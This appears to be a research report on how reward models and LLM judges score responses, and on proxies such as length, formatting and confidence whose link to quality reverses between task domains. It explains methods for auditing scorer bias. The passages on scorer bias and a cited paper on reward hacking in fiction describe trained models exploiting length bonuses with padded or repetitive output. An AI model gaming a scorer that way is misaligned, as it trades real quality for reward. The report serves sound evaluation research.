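# Quality proxies whose meaning reverses between task domains

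## How AI outputs are scored and what a quality proxy is

A language model can write many responses to one prompt, and its developers need to tell which are better. People can judge some thousands of responses, but training takes far more, so developers use other models to give many of them a score or a verdict. These automatic scorers respond to some of what makes a response good. They also respond to quality proxies, which are features that tend to accompany good responses without making them good, such as a certain length, a confident tone or smooth prose.

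The same proxy can indicate a better answer in one kind of task and a worse answer in another. Longer answers tend to be better when someone asks for a plan but worse when someone asks for the date of an event. If a scorer learns from requests for plans that longer is better and applies that rule to requests for dates, it will repeatedly score worse answers higher.

### From comparisons to scores

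Most scorers start from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the preferred one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The annotator prefers a response explaining that air molecules scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths over one that attributes the color to "the atmosphere and stuff".

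The label marks one response as better than another, but the chosen response is often not correct, and both may be wrong, as Lambert notes in the book chapter *Preference Data*. Some annotators grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, which developers then reduce to a binary choice. The label's meaning also depends on the task. For mathematics, developers can build pairs automatically by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one. For instruction-following, they can pair a poem that obeys a constraint, such as starting every sentence with the letter g, with one that ignores it. In open conversation, the label records which response a person liked better.

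To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the strength is written as e^r, so that r can be any number, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding five points to both scores changes nothing. The comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt, a point that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make in *Reward Bias Substitution*. For anyone auditing a scorer this means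 that a bias towards length has to be looked for between two answers to the same question. Comparing the raw scores of answers to different questions can mislead.

A reward model is a model that learns the function r from preference pairs. It is usually a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number once the model has read the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training repeats a short cycle:

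1. Score the chosen response and the rejected response.
2. Subtract the second score from the first.
3. Compute the loss, −log σ(difference).
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the loss smaller.

If the chosen response is ahead by two points, the loss is 0.13. If it is behind by two points, the loss is 2.13, so the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly have the most influence on its parameters. The loss contains no term for the annotator's reasons, so any feature that helps to predict the label can lower it, even if that feature played no part in the choice. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a study of seven preference datasets, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) write that features "need not be causal in order for models to learn them".

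Human preferences depend on context and have many dimensions, but the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes them as "squashed into one number" when developers fit a reward model. A reward model also has to score many tasks and output types, whereas older automatic metrics for translation or summarisation tended to measure one narrow aspect of one task, as Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. This breadth makes it possible for a proxy's meaning to reverse between tasks.

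An LLM judge does the same job but does not necessarily go through this training. A developer prompts an existing language model to act as an impartial judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes two formats: a pointwise judge gives one response an absolute score, and a pairwise judge chooses between two. The prompt may include a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as accuracy and relevance. A pairwise judge returns only a choice, so an auditor needs many pairs to see a tendency that would appear as a difference in a reward model's scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a pairwise judge also took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware. The judges in that study had learned from a larger model's verdicts, so the categories of judge and reward model overlap.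 This report uses "scorer" for both where the difference does not matter.

### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, the scorer scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. This penalty is β times the divergence between the new policy and the original, so a larger β keeps the two closer. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. If β is 0.5, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about seven, so a modest bonus for length can make the policy's answers much longer.

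Best-of-N is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses, the scorer ranks them, and the user gets the top one. If developers then train the policy on the top-ranked responses, this is called rejection sampling. Lambert says it typically uses 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

Leaderboards use the same mathematics to rank whole models. On Arena, a public site formerly called LMArena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote. The site's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, fits the Bradley-Terry formula to those votes, estimating one strength for each model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. Other leaderboards use an LLM judge instead of visitors.

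Voters also respond to style. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, added terms to the regression for the length of the answer and its counts of headers, bold elements and lists. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. In the LMSYS version, the length difference gets its own coefficient, as each model does. That is sensible if extra length sways voters equally on every prompt, but one coefficient cannot describe an effect that helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

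### Quality proxies, domains and slopes

Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Examples include a word count and a yes-or-no test for bullet points. A domain is a kind of task with its own standard of a good answer, such as correctness in mathematics, or accuracy and safety for the particular patient in medical advice. Two questions on the same topic, such as the same dinner, can belong to different domains.

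The target slope of a feature in a domain is the percentage of response pairs in which the better response, by that domain's standard, has more of the feature, minus the percentage in which it has less. If the longer response is better in 70 pairs out of 100 and the shorter one in 30, the target slope of length is +40 percentage points. Features overlap, so a raw count can attribute one feature's effect to another. Movva and colleagues address this by regressing annotators' choices on the difference in a feature while controlling for the difference in word count. Where the standard is correctness, annotators may prefer an incorrect response, in which case the target slope needs labels from an answer key or an expert.

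The scorer slope is how much a scorer's preference changes when a response has more of the feature. It is clearest in counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made such pairs by having a language model rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. Human annotators preferred the longer version in 33.7% of cases, and four reward models preferred it in 60.1% on average. Across five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the mean correlation with preference was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a reward model, so the two slopes had opposite signs on these questions.

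Both slopes can vary for the same feature. Lamparth and colleagues measure a reward model's "linear reliance" on a set of features, meaning the coefficients of the best straight-line approximation to its scores, and they stress that the result depends on the texts used to measure it. A scorer may well have one slope for length on legal questions and another on jokes, so the useful comparison is between its slope and the target slope in the same domain.

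### When the direction changes

Some features make no difference to quality in any domain. Using one space or two after a full stop should not affect how good an answer is, so a nonzero scorer slope for that feature is a mistake. Such mistakes are easy to learn because an irrelevant feature can correlate with the label in a dataset. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that in the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, the odds of being the chosen response were 22.7 times as high for responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step", although announcing help does not solve the problem.

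Other features matter more in some domains than in others. Correct spelling can decide whether a job application succeeds and hardly matters in brainstorming notes, but it harms neither. A scorer that applies one average weight to spelling will give it too little weight in the application and too much in the notes, but will still correctly count it in the output's favor.

A sign reversal is a different problem: the target slope is positive in one domain and negative in another. Consider two requests from someone cooking a holiday dinner. The first is "What temperature should the inside of a turkey reach?" and a good answer is "165°F (74°C)." The second is "Plan a turkey dinner for twelve, starting from a frozen bird." Now add this paragraph to both answers:

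A frozen turkey needs about a day in the fridge for every four to five pounds, so a 16-pound bird should come out of the freezer four days ahead. It should rest for half an hour after roasting, which also frees the oven for the side dishes.

The extra paragraph on thawing is close to essential in the plan, since a cook without it may find the turkey still frozen on the morning of the dinner. The same paragraph is equally true in the answer about temperature, but there it delays the number the reader asked for. If a scorer adds 0.8 points for the paragraph, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 69% chance that the longer version is preferred in each case, so the scorer ranks the two temperature answers in the wrong order.

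Removing length from the score does not solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true quality of a response does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. Length is not spurious in this sense when its relationship to quality reverses between domains, because it carries real information in both. Giving it a slope of zero would therefore be wrong for both the plan and the temperature.

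### Counting the features

Five features are candidates for reversal, and each needs a definition that a program or a rater can apply.

| Feature | What it is | A usual way to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | How much text there is | Words or tokens, with headings, bold text and lists counted separately |
| Confidence | How certain the wording sounds | A rating by a person or a language model, or the probability the response states |
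| Hedging | Wording that marks a claim as uncertain or conditional | Matches to a list such as "probably" and "it depends", per 100 words |
| Fluency | How grammatical and smooth the prose is | Errors per 100 words, or a rating |
| Typicality | How probable the text is under a language model | Average log-probability per token |

Simple counts can measure a lot. Ravuru and Srivastava use yes-or-no tests such as "more than 300 words", and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of bias in reward models, finds refusals by searching for set phrases. Phrase searches are easy to run and repeatable, but a list of hedging words that includes "may" will match "you may begin" and miss "I wouldn't bet on it". Movva and colleagues instead asked a language model which of two responses showed more of a feature, recording +1, −1 or 0. This method handles paraphrase better, though the model may introduce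 its own biases.

Some of these features are easy to confuse. Confidence and hedging are not exact opposites, since a sentence like "The bridge opened in 1932" contains neither a hedge nor a claim of certainty. Expressed confidence also differs from internal confidence, which is how concentrated a model's own probabilities are on the words it writes. Internal confidence is not visible in the text, and a model can write "I am certain" while its probabilities are spread over several answers. Measuring typicality also requires a model's probabilities, but any language model can supply them, including one that did not write the text. Typicality overlaps with fluency because garbled sentences are improbable, but a fresh metaphor can be both fluent and improbable.

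### Right on average, wrong in a whole domain

Suppose that 80% of a scorer's prompts ask for plans and 20% ask for quick facts. The longer of two answers is better 75% of the time for plans and 25% of the time for facts. A scorer that always picks the longer answer is right 65% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), so the rule looks weak but useful. On facts, however, it is right 25% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

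The numbers are invented, but Movva and colleagues did find features that annotators favoured in one dataset and disfavoured in another. More data in the same proportions would not fix this, because a single slope fitted to the mixture reflects the average. The errors also don't cancel out when the policy writes more candidates. If best-of-16 is used on the question about the turkey's temperature and nothing else separates the candidates, the cook gets the longest of the sixteen answers.

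## Measuring which way a feature points in each domain

An auditor needs the target slope in each domain to tell whether a scorer's preference is a mistake. Measuring the slope requires response pairs, verdicts by the domain's own standard, and a regression. It doesn't require a scorer, so the auditor can measure it before examining one.

### A procedure for target slopes

1. Fix the domains. Group the prompts by what makes an answer good, before looking at any verdicts. Anyone who draws the boundaries afterwards can usually find some grouping in which a feature reverses by chance.
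2. Define the feature in terms that do not judge quality. "Under 50 words" works, but "suitably brief" already contains the verdict.
3. Collect pairs of responses that differ in the feature and get a verdict on each pair by the domain's standard: an answer key for mathematics, a clinician for medical advice, the intended readers for fiction. Use the same models to write the responses in every domain.
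4. Within each domain, regress the verdict on the difference in the feature, controlling for the difference in length.
5. Report each domain's slope with an interval around it.

The regression in step 4 is

P(A is better) = σ(α + β_d · Δf + γ_d · Δℓ)

where Δf is the amount of the feature in response A minus the amount in B, Δℓ is the difference in word count, d is the domain and σ is the sigmoid function. The sign of β_d is the direction in which the feature points in that domain. If Δf is in standard deviations and β_d is 0.3, one standard deviation more of the feature multiplies A's odds by e^0.3, or about 1.35, which turns an even contest into a 57% chance of winning. The constant α absorbs any tendency to favour whichever response comes first.

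The regression includes a length term because many features correlate with length. Suppose that jokes on a help forum are mostly one-liners and that readers like long replies. Jokes would then lose most of their comparisons even if nobody minded them. The effect of length can also reverse between domains, so each domain needs its own γ_d. However, a worked example or a caveat takes up words, so holding length constant removes part of its effect. It is safer to run the regression with and without the length term and report both slopes.

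Determining which way a feature points can take hundreds of pairs per domain. With n pairs that differ in the feature, the 95% interval around a slope near zero is roughly ±196/√n percentage points, or ±20 points for 100 pairs and ±6 for 1,000. A slope of 8 points needs about 600 pairs before its interval excludes zero. A reversal is established only if the interval is entirely above zero in one domain and below zero in another. A slope of +12 in one domain and −1 ± 6 in another shows only that the effect is weaker in the second domain.

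These slopes are correlations. Finding out what readers react to takes counterfactual pairs.

### Letting the data suggest the features

To use this procedure, an auditor must already know which features to test. Movva and colleagues built a method that finds candidate features in the preference data.

The method uses a model to convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. For each pair, it subtracts the embedding of response B from that of response A. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that must reconstruct its input from only a few active features, here about four out of 32 for any one pair. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it and negative if B does.

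At this stage the features are only numbers. To name one, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature's value is especially large and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different samples. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, uses each description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description whose labels best match the feature's values. They discard the feature if that match is not statistically significant.

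The last step is to run the length-controlled regression on each feature. Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate, which is how much more often A wins when A has more of the feature than when B does. They shuffle the order of the two responses, so a change of +8 points means the response with more of the feature wins about 54% of the time and loses 46%, at equal length. This change is the target slope restricted to pairs that differ in the feature, with annotators' choices as the standard.

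The features predict choices much better on some datasets than on others. On average across five datasets, they achieve 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. On HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, they achieve only 30%, so the listed features leave out much of what decides those choices.

### Reversals between datasets

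The method trains a separate autoencoder for each dataset, so a feature from one has no exact counterpart in another. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues picked twelve broadly applicable descriptions and had GPT-5-mini label 10,000 random pairs in each of five datasets. They then ran the same length-controlled regression, leaving out any feature that occurred in under 5% of a dataset's pairs.

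Besides HH-RLHF and votes from Arena, the datasets were:

- Reddit, where the preferred response is the comment with more upvotes
- PRISM, in which a demographically diverse group of people discuss contested topics with 21 models
- Community Alignment, whose annotators choose among four answers written to reflect different values

The same feature often changed the win rate in one direction on Reddit and Arena and in the opposite direction on the other three datasets. The table combines results from this test with features that the method learned separately in each dataset. The numbers are changes in win rate, in percentage points.

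| Feature | Favoured | Disfavoured | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal tone and jokes | Reddit and Arena | PRISM (informal tone), HH-RLHF (flippant jokes) | The same descriptions applied to every dataset |
| Definitive statements | Reddit: a definitive answer, +8 | PRISM: a definitive opinion, −8 | Two separately learned features |
| Refusals | HH-RLHF: complying with a violent or illegal request, −14 | Arena: refusing a request, −31 | Two separately learned features |

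Informality is the most reliable of the three because one labeller applied the same definition everywhere. But twelve features in five datasets give up to 60 slopes. If every true slope were zero, about three of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero, so a small flip in a single dataset is weak evidence of a real reversal.

Definitive statements mean different things in the two datasets, even though their figures look perfectly symmetrical. On Reddit the feature is a definite answer to someone's question, while in PRISM it is a definite opinion where the response could have stayed neutral, often on subjects like abortion or religion. Declining to give any opinion on controversial topics also lowered a response's win rate in PRISM, by 14 points. The annotators seem to have wanted responses to engage with the topic without taking sides, which a single scale from hedged to definitive cannot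 measure.

The refusals differ for another reason. In the Arena pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had complied. HH-RLHF also contains harmful requests, so the tasks overlap, but the raters applied different standards. Arena's visitors typed the requests themselves and voted for the model that fulfilled them. Those votes have the wrong sign by a safety standard, and Movva and colleagues later relabeled some of them. If an auditor used Arena votes as the target for safety prompts, the measured slope would be wrong even if the estimate were precise.

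### Changes of size and changes of sign

A second method starts from a fixed list. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, tested 40 traits, such as "is more concise" and "is more polite". For each pair and trait, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash picks the response that shows more of the trait, or marks both or neither. The toolkit compares these picks with the human choices and computes

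strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait separates the two responses. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance. A random pick would match the human choice half the time, so κ here is twice the rate of agreement minus one. Strength is relevance times κ, which equals the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of all pairs. This is the target slope, expressed as a fraction and without a control for length. κ alone is the slope among the pairs that differ on the trait.

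On Arena, for example, one response had more structured formatting than the other in 71% of pairs. The more structured response won 62% of those pairs and lost 38%, so the slope is +24 points among differing pairs and +17 points (71% of 24) over all pairs. The table gives the slope over all pairs, with the slope among differing pairs in parentheses. MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each judged by several people.

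| Trait | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | +23 (+50) | +17 (+24) | +9 (+46) |
| More concise | −29 (−44) | −9 (−20) | −23 (−29) |
| More polite | +14 (+41) | +1 (+1) | +15 (+26) |
| More casual language | +1 (+20) | +2 (+20) | −5 (−30) |
| Ends with a follow-up question | +2 (+18) | −3 (−14) | +4 (+16) |

Formatting, concision and politeness show no reversal. The effects of formatting and concision change in size but keep their sign. Politeness goes from a clear advantage to no detectable effect in Arena, where the interval runs from −1 to +2. Over all pairs, formatting appears to matter least in PRISM because the two responses differed in formatting in only 20% of PRISM's pairs. Where they did differ, PRISM's annotators favoured structure almost as strongly as MultiPref's and about twice as strongly as Arena's.

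Casual language and follow-up questions change sign between domains. Their overall effects are small, but for casual language this is mainly because few pairs differ in it. When pairs do differ, the more casual response wins 60% of the time on Arena and 35% in PRISM. A scorer with Arena's slope would often be wrong on those PRISM pairs, but these errors would barely affect its overall accuracy. An auditor should therefore report both the slope among differing pairs and the share of pairs that differ.

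Trait labels are a weak point because they can depend on which model assigns them. Findeis and colleagues labelled a large set of model comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then relabelled them with Claude Haiku 4.5. Where both labellers found a significant effect, they agreed on its sign 95.5% of the time, but their results for some traits differed greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as more polite than GPT-4o's (a strength of +0.47), while Claude Haiku rated them as less polite (−0.22). For GPT-5.1-Chat, the strength of casual language was 0.03 with one labeller and 0.63 with the other. A reversal in politeness or casual language needs to be checked with a second labeller before anyone relies on it.

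The reversal for casual language has some independent support, because Movva and colleagues also found it between Arena and PRISM, using a different labeller and controlling for length. The two methods seem to disagree on confidence. In PRISM, Findeis and colleagues find a slope of +10 for "makes more confident statements", whereas Movva and colleagues find −8 for definitive opinions. These results can both be true, since an answer can be confident about what a law says without taking a side on it. Confident answers may also have been longer, and only Movva and colleagues control for length. The auditor can't assign a sign to confidence in PRISM until they have settled its definition.

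### A different task or different people?

A feature that reverses direction between Reddit and PRISM does not necessarily reverse between tasks, because the two datasets differ in what people asked for, who judged the answers, and who wrote them (Reddit users for Reddit, language models for PRISM). Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. Their slopes therefore measure what people prefer on open-ended prompts and can't show whether informal or definitive answers are more often correct.

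The way responses are generated limits which features can be measured. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its answers independently from 21 models, and the answers differed in tone, style and whether the model engaged at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those differed mainly in content. If no pair contains a refusal, the data cannot yield a slope for refusals.

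The choice of prompts can also produce a misleading slope. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that annotators disliked responses that raised sustainability when the prompt hadn't asked about it. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes to protect the environment. The slope is accurate for prompts like that but would probably be wrong for a question about the environmental impact of clothing.

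Two invented cases show why the distinction between tasks and people matters. Each number is the target slope of informal tone, in percentage points.

| Case | Judges | Casual chat | Policy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum readers | +12 | −4 |
| 1 | Hired annotators | +6 | −10 |
| 2 | Forum readers | +12 | +8 |
| 2 | Hired annotators | −6 | −10 |

In both cases, forum readers' votes on casual chat give +12 and hired annotators' verdicts on policy questions give −10, so these two measurements alone can't distinguish the cases. In case 1, the task accounts for 16 points of the 22-point difference, and both groups' scores change sign between tasks. In case 2, the task accounts for only 4 points, and neither group's score changes sign. A reward model receives the prompt, so in case 1 it can learn to treat policy questions differently. It usually receives no information about the reader,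 so in case 2 training on prompts and responses can't make it satisfy both groups.

One way to separate the two is to hold the task fixed and vary the people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read samples of the disagreements to find the causes. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%, respectively. For a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators were split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

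People may disagree over a single pair because they have opposite slopes or because each person is inconsistent. To test this in Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues gave every annotator a separate slope, drawn from a normal distribution. The slope for prose instead of lists averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, by far the largest spread of any feature. About a fifth of that distribution lies above zero, and they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. The annotators started their own conversations, so part of the spread may come from what they asked about.

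Average verdicts vary less between groups of annotators than verdicts vary between individuals. Findeis and colleagues compared the verdicts of experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo on the same 10,000 MultiPref pairs. The slope for verbosity was +30 to +32 for experts, +37 for non-experts and +38 for the model. No trait differed by more than 8 points between any two sets of verdicts, and the traits that differed most all kept their sign. Replacing one broad group of annotators with another may therefore change the size of a slope more often than its direction, at least for general chat prompts. This is some evidence that the larger flips between datasets don't come from the annotators alone, though visitors to a public website may differ from recruited annotators in ways that MultiPref can't show.

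The opposite approach is to keep the people the same and vary the task. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, come close to this by splitting votes on one platform, Arena, by topic. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons, told it which response had won each one, and asked it to infer why. Humour and engagement were almost never reasons in computer science but were common in arts and humanities. Thoroughness was most common in politics and in agriculture and food, while concision was most common in general knowledge and sports.

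That pattern is consistent with a reversal in the slope of length but doesn't show one. Vodrahalli and colleagues told GPT-4o to phrase every reason as wanting more of some quality, and they counted how often each reason applied to the winning response. To get a slope, they would also need to count how often the losing response had more of that quality. The judges may also differ between domains, since the visitors who ask about code may not be those who ask about poems. Findeis and colleagues attached topic labels to their Arena conversations, so an auditor could compute a signed slope for each topic from the same data.

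Online communities offer sharper contrasts, but they differ in their people as well as their tasks. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict which of two comments got more net votes in 45 Reddit communities, using 19 attributes such as verbosity, humour and directness. The model gives each attribute a weight in each community, and verbosity's weight is highest in r/AskHistorians, where people ask for detailed historical explanations. The weights are always positive and add up to one, so they show how much an attribute matters but not in which direction.

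Li and colleagues checked the direction for verbosity, measured as the number of characters. Verbosity correlated with votes at +0.12 in r/AskHistorians and at −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs, where people share short animations. The signs are opposite, as one would expect, but both correlations are weak and the second is close to zero. The correlations also cannot show whether r/AskHistorians users would want long comments on animations.

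An auditor can answer that kind of question with a crossed design, in which every annotator judges pairs from every domain and the same models write all the responses. The regression then has a slope for each domain and an adjustment for each annotator, so the difference between the domain slopes no longer depends on who judged which task. With 30 annotators, two domains and 40 differing pairs per person in each, there are 1,200 verdicts per domain, which would give an interval of about ±6 points if the verdicts were independent. Verdicts from one person tend to be similar, so the interval should come from resampling whole annotators instead of single pairs, which will usually make it wider.

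In a domain with an answer key, the key replaces the annotators, so it doesn't matter who judged. In other domains, the slopes can also go out of date. Li and colleagues' model predicted votes from 2022 with 84.9% accuracy and votes from January 2023 with 69.3%. New topics may explain part of the drop, but an auditor who relies on community votes should record when they were cast and remeasure the slopes on newer votes.

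## Length and formatting

People who compare answers to open-ended requests usually prefer the longer one. In mathematics, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to be wrong when it is longer. Because the first result concerns answers and the second concerns the reasoning before them, the two don't show that the meaning of length reverses between domains. For several other tasks, including fiction, nobody seems to have measured how quality changes with length.

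### Open-ended requests

Voters on Arena favour longer answers even when accuracy is equal. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a statistical model of voters' choices to 115,396 English-language comparisons. They controlled for formatting, tone, which LLM wrote the response, and factual accuracy, which an LLM judge scored from 0 to 10. On an average prompt, a response one standard deviation longer (roughly three times as many tokens) won 60% of the time, while a response with a perfect accuracy score beat one scored 7, which reflects a minor error, 57% of the time.

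The effect of length varies with the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues summarised each prompt with three scores, chosen to predict how winning responses differ from losing ones. When one of these scores is a standard deviation above average, the longer response's win rate rises from 60% to 66%. The length coefficient is 0.39 at the average score and falls by 0.26 for each standard deviation below it, so it reaches zero at 1.5 standard deviations below average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 7% of prompts lie beyond that point. This calculation assumes the trend stays linear in the tail, but it suggests that shorter answers have the advantage on only a small minority of Arena prompts. The researchers also estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter responses on an average prompt. They could not link votes by the same person, so part of that 9% may reflect what people wanted that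 day.

Extra length matters most when answers are short. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. Among shorter answers, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. Among answers above the median length, the odds rose by only 6%.

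Voters probably reward what the extra words contain. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to judge altered versions of its own answers. Detailed versions beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times lost to the single copy more often than it won, and so did an answer full of broad, unrelated details. Human annotators in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test also tended to reject padded responses. A positive target slope in chat therefore means that longer answers usually contain more of what people want, so lengthening a given answer would not necessarily improve it.

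People's comments suggest the same thing. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response and 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for brevity in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

### Length-sensitive and length-neutral queries

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), Bu, Huo and colleagues argue that the right length for an answer depends on the query. They call a query length-sensitive if people want a detailed answer, as with "Explain to me like I'm five", and length-neutral if people want a direct one, as with a question about what makes garlic spicy. They tested this on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions.

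| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Error rate on length-sensitive pairs | Error rate on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 19% | 64% |
| Odin, which separates out length and discards it | 58% | 45% | 39% |

The standard reward model did worse than chance on the length-neutral pairs. Removing length reduced those errors but more than doubled the errors on the length-sensitive pairs, so overall accuracy fell. Bu and colleagues' method, which weights length according to the prompt, reached 63%.

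These numbers do not show that the effect of length on preference reverses with the query, because the researchers sorted the pairs by outcome. They put a pair in the length-neutral group if annotators had chosen the shorter answer, and in the length-sensitive group otherwise. The name "length-neutral" is misleading because the shorter answer won every pair in that group. Even if annotators had picked at random, both groups would exist, and any scorer that favours length would fail mostly in the group where the shorter answer won. Showing a reversal would require sorting the queries before looking at the votes, then finding that preference falls as length increases in one group.

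Bu and colleagues come closer to this with data from four Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and the law. The correlation between human ratings and length varied in size but was positive in all four.

### Advice, medicine and tutoring

A short answer can leave out something the reader needs to make a decision. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared answers that models wrote with and without a cue that the user prefers brevity. With the cue, the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median fell from 530 words to 152, and the share of critical items fell from 96% to 89%. Both models cut optional items more heavily than critical ones. Most of the loss came from the answers being shorter, so longer answers tend to be better here if the standard is completeness.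 The effect of length varies by model, however, and DeepSeek lost only 7 percentage points after cutting 71% of its words.

In medicine, the relationship between length and preference needs to be estimated separately from the relationship between length and safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred responses to clinical cases were systematically longer than the rejected ones, and that preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical parts of the grading rubric. These two results don't establish that longer clinical answers are less safe, because the slope of length against safety could still be zero.

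The clearest negative result for length in text that a reader sees comes from tutoring. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined how confused students responded to an AI tutor's replies. Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even at the same length. The study did not vary length experimentally, so students with deeper difficulties may have received longer replies.

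### Long-form writing and fiction

Preferred answers are also longer when the task calls for a long text. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set for reward models in which every response has at least 200 tokens. The table gives the average response length in tokens.

| Task | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 1,463 | 1,013 | +44% |
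| Answers from retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | +55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | +33% |
| Writing (articles, stories, reports) | 2,779 | 2,090 | +33% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | +5% |

The reasoning labels came from an answer key, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the rest. The length gaps in the model-labeled data may therefore partly reflect the judges' bias toward longer responses. The preferred responses also came more often from large proprietary models, which may write better and longer responses.

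Length and quality can be almost impossible to separate in text that models write naturally. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs at several intended levels of quality, and in 99.3% of comparisons the longer output was also the one intended to be better. Regression cannot separate features that coincide so closely, so the study generated new outputs that reversed which one in each pair was longer and had the same annotators judge the pairs again. This design is useful for an auditor with the same problem, although asking for a certain number of words may also change the quality.

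No one seems to have measured the slope for fiction. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) provides 1,800 human-validated preference pairs across eight creative genres, but the two texts in each pair are matched for length, so the pairs can't be used to estimate a slope. Two other papers describe problems with length. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults such as stories that run past 2,000 words with repeated epilogues, or that repeat the same confrontation with a new villain. *UniCreative* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning often write too little in long narratives and too much in short forms. The direction of the slope may well depend on the form, but neither paper reports how often readers prefer the longer story.

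### Reasoning traces

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before answering. On the same mathematics problem, wrong traces are usually longer than right ones.

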